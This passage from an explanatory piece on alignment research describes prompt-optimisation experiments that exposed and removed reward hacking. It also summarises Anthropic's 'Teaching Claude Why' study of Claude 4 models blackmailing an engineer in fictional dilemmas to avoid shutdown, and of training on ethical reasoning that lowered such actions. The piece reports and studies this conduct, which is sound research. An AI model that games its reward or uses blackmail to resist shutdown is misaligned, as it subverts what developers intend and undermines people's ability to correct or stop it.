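The researchers then had a language model delete the parts of the instructions that described the hack. Hacking decreased, and the true reward, which measures what the developer wanted, increased. The flawed reward fell, as expected when a model stops exploiting it. For the questions with hints, the true reward was the share of correct answers. For the other tasks, language model judges assigned it using different criteria from those used in training. The judges that identified hacking and mentions of it agreed with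 human annotators on 88% of labels.

The instruction, unlike a passing remark in a model's reasoning, helps to cause the hack, so deleting it can stop the hack. The deletion also came after optimisation had finished. If the researchers had resumed optimisation with the same flawed reward, that reward would have encouraged the second model to put the instruction back, perhaps in milder words.

In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. In most runs, the researchers had to prompt the second model explicitly to look for hacks, because it seemed to avoid suggesting them, and they told the model that edited the instructions which hack to remove. The tasks involved only simple hacks that need no written reasoning. If a model already behaves badly without instructions, the optimised text need not mention that behaviour. In a few cases,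 the instructions also produced hacking indirectly, without describing it.

Prompt optimisation can also help with reward repair, because the developer can use a description of a hack to work out what to fix. For example, the developer could remove the hints from the questions, or hide the model's comments from the grader in the word task. If a model has already learned a hack through reinforcement learning, its answers can serve as examples for the second model, which tries to describe the behaviour as instructions. In at least one task, adding these examples significantly increased the reward the final instructions earned.

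### Training on reasons

In all these experiments, the reward encouraged the behaviour. Anthropic had a different problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that training had not rewarded this behaviour but had failed to prepare the models for such situations. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, with few examples of how to behave when the models could use tools and act on their own. In those situations, they seemed to fall back on what they had learned from their original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

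The most obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The researchers collected about 10,000 examples in which the assistant could have done something unethical but didn't. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these reduced the average rate of harmful actions in three tests from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then told the model that wrote the examples to think carefully about ethics and to be open about its uncertainty, and they removed this instruction before training. The assistant in the examples still behaved well, but it now explained its reasons more often instead of just ignoring the unethical option. Training on the best version reduced harmful actions to about 3%, and a set almost three times as large reduced them to about 1%.

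A low rate of misbehaviour on tests that resemble the training examples doesn't prove that a model behaves well elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the rate there, but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of this training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from the training examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't received this training.

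The researchers therefore wrote a different set of examples in which a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. This set had 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the larger set, but matched its result on the original tests. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in the separate assessment. That assessment is better evidence of removal because it covers many situations unlike the advice examples, although Anthropic also designed it.

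The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions after training was 19%. The examples contained explanations addressed to the user but no private chain of thought, so this method didn't directly train the reasoning a monitor would read.

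Documents can also teach a model reasons. The researchers trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, many of them about ordinary difficult conversations. The blackmail rate in tests fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, though the tasks in that stage were themselves meant to discourage harmful behaviour.

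Removing blackmail with such training is easier than removing reward hacking with a penalty, because nothing in the later training rewarded blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it, and that developers also need rewards consistent with the constitution.
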